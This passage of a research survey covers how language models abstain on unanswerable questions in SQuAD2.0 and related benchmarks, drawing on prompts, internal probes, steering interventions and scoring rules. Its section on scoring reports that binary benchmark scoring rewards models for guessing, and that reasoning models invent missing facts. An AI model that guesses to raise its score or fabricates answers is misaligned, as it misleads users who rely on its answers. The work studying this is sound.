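Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a model's operator places before the user's question. It instructs the model to respond "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision.

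They nonetheless doubt that a system prompt can fix what they see as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. Their own result is partial evidence against this inability. A model that couldn't recognise unanswerable questions would respond to the prompt by abstaining more often on all questions, and its precision would fall. Since precision held up, the models must have been able to recognise that at least some of the questions they had previously answered were unanswerable. But the prompt describes much the same situations as the benchmark, so it may help less with kinds of unanswerable question it doesn't describe.

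### Signals inside the model

If a change of wording can produce so many correct abstentions, the model's internal state may already encode whether a question is answerable, even when the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, on that internal state.

Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable SQuAD2.0 questions, using the last layer's output for the first word the model generated. With the plain prompt, the probe for Flan-T5 identified unanswerable questions with an F1 of 89.9, compared with 37.3 for the model's own responses. The probes for Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML scored 90.4 and 82.8. Adding the hint to the prompt barely changed the probes' scores, so the hint mainly affected whether the models used information they already had.

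A probe might instead detect annotation artifacts, since some SQuAD2.0 questions are recognisable without the passage. Artifacts are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because question-only models predict answerability in SQuAD2.0 only slightly better than chance, and probes trained on one dataset still worked on the others, though less well.

Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the information affects the model's behavior. They took Flan-UL2's internal state at the first generated word and removed the direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Abstention F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while exact match on answerable questions fell from 87.1 to 82.0. The removal therefore had side effects on answerable questions, but it reduced abstention performance more.

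Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for similar signals in five reasoning models. They used maths problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting key information or adding unrealistic conditions. They told the models in the prompt to make no additional assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The table shows how often the models did so, before and after an intervention that Liu and colleagues designed.

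| Model | Released | Abstained | With the intervention | Accuracy on solvable problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | January 2025 | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0%, 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | January 2025 | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7%, 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | January 2025 | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4%, 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9%, 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6%, 65.0% |

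Allowing the models to abstain was therefore not enough here, although it had removed most of the failures on SQuAD2.0. When the models failed, they either made up the missing information and answered, or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning in these failed cases and asked for an immediate answer. On more than half of the problems where a model had run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at one of the interruptions. They also asked the models to explain why the problem had no solution, and many of the explanations were correct. But by asking this, they told the models that something was wrong with the problem. Asking the same question about solvable problems would show how often models invent a flaw when someone suggests there is one.

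The probes avoid this difficulty because they read the model's internal state without asking it anything. Their accuracy increased during reasoning, and most probes exceeded 80% by the end. The intervention monitors this signal as the model reasons and guides the model towards abstaining when the signal suggests that a problem is unsolvable. Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. The gains were smaller on a second set of maths problems, between 7 and 30 points.

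The word "knowingly" in the title overstates the evidence, which doesn't show that the model is aware of a mistake in the way a person would be. A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract a problem's answerability from the model's internal numbers, and the intervention shows that this information is good enough to improve decisions.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, brought this work back to SQuAD2.0 with newer models. They tested ten small open models from 2024 to 2026, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions each from SQuAD2.0, MuSiQue and a set of questions with no known answer. Before the model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible word. The researchers compared the highest-scoring word that could begin an answer with the highest-scoring word that could begin an abstention:

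Δ = score of the best answering word − score of the best abstaining word

A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering. Its sign agreed with the model's eventual response in 97.6% of cases.

They then measured how well Δ separates answerable from unanswerable questions, using the probability that a random answerable question has a higher Δ than a random unanswerable one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The average over all models and datasets was 0.811. The lowest of the 30 results was 0.640, for Llama 3.2 3B (September 2024) on SQuAD2.0. Even this internal measure separated the SQuAD2.0 questions poorly for that model, perhaps because the unanswerable ones were written to look answerable.

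The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen-3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma-3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues traced this tendency to a small share of each network's components, typically about 5%. Components that favour answering act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small classifier trained on these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ alone. This suggests that some information about answerability is lost before the model responds.

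### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmark scoring encourages models to answer when they should abstain. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. Developers who select models by these scores will therefore favour models that guess.

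Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives partial credit. They argue that a few special tests of hallucination can't outweigh this, and propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead. Each question would state a confidence target t. A right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points. Answering then earns on average

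p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability of being correct, is greater than the target t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

SQuAD2.0 is a partial exception to their criticism, because it gives full credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions. Let q be the probability that the passage lacks the answer, and s the F1 that the model's best span would earn on average if the passage does contain it. Abstaining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q) × s, so abstaining is better when

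q > s / (1 + s)

On SQuAD2.0, a model with a good candidate answer (an expected score of s = 0.9 if the question is answerable) should abstain only when q, the probability that the question is unanswerable, is above 0.47. With a poor candidate (s = 0.5), it should abstain when q is above 0.33. A model that always guesses will therefore do badly.

But the incentive to guess returns when the passage clearly contains the answer. If the passage names three treaties and the model can't determine which one the question refers to, picking one at random has a higher expected score than abstaining, because q is close to zero. SQuAD2.0 gives models credit for abstaining when evidence is missing, but not when they are uncertain how to interpret the evidence they have. Every question in CODAH and AdversarialQA has an answer, so abstaining never receives credit and the criticism applies fully.

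The mathematics shows that guessing raises the expected score under these rules, but it offers less evidence that the rules are a major cause of models' behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on this by changing the rewards during training. Moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without severely damaging performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards can therefore change how often a model abstains, but this doesn't establish how much of the guessing in existing models comes from benchmark scores.

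Kalai and colleagues give a second cause, which begins in pretraining. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from a general pattern, so it tends to get such facts wrong if they appeared only once in its training data. They also set out both causes in a May 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The pretraining argument explains errors of memory better than errors on SQuAD2.0, where the model is given the relevant passage.

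### Recent scores on the three datasets

Recent SQuAD2.0 results use measures too different to form a single record of progress, and none can be compared directly with the leaderboard's F1 scores. Vendrow and colleagues counted large language models' errors on 250 of the questions, Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention without scoring the answers with F1, and Nguyen and colleagues measured the models' leaning before the models generated any text.

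Rahman and colleagues' 2026 AdversarialQA scores come from small models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how larger or newer models would perform.

Older CODAH results, such as RoBERTa's from 2020, also don't show how well current models perform. To be useful, a new score would need to be reported with the model's date and version, the exact prompt, and a check on whether the model had trained on the questions.

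### Abstention in deployed use

The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions matters in deployment, as it does for a SQuAD2.0 score. GPT-4o averages 75% accuracy and 69% recall on AbstentionBench. If it had those rates in use and never abstained on an answerable question, then with 50 unanswerable questions in 1,000, it would wrongly answer about 16 of them and make about 238 mistakes on the other 950. With 500 unanswerable questions, the figures would be 155 and 125. Better accuracy would help users more in the first case, and better abstention would help more in the second.

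Real questions differ from those in the benchmark, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Deployed systems may also search the web, which can make a question answerable, or ask the user what they meant and then give a useful answer. Most tests leave out these options. AbstentionBench gives credit for asking but scores only one response, so it doesn't measure whether the user eventually gets the right information.

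Of the three benchmarks, SQuAD2.0 most closely resembles the task of a system that must answer from a company's own documents. The evidence suggests that the operator of such a system can easily improve it by adding an explicit instruction about missing answers to the system prompt. The effect will vary with the model and the documents, so the operator would have to test the finished system on answerable questions and similar unanswerable ones.
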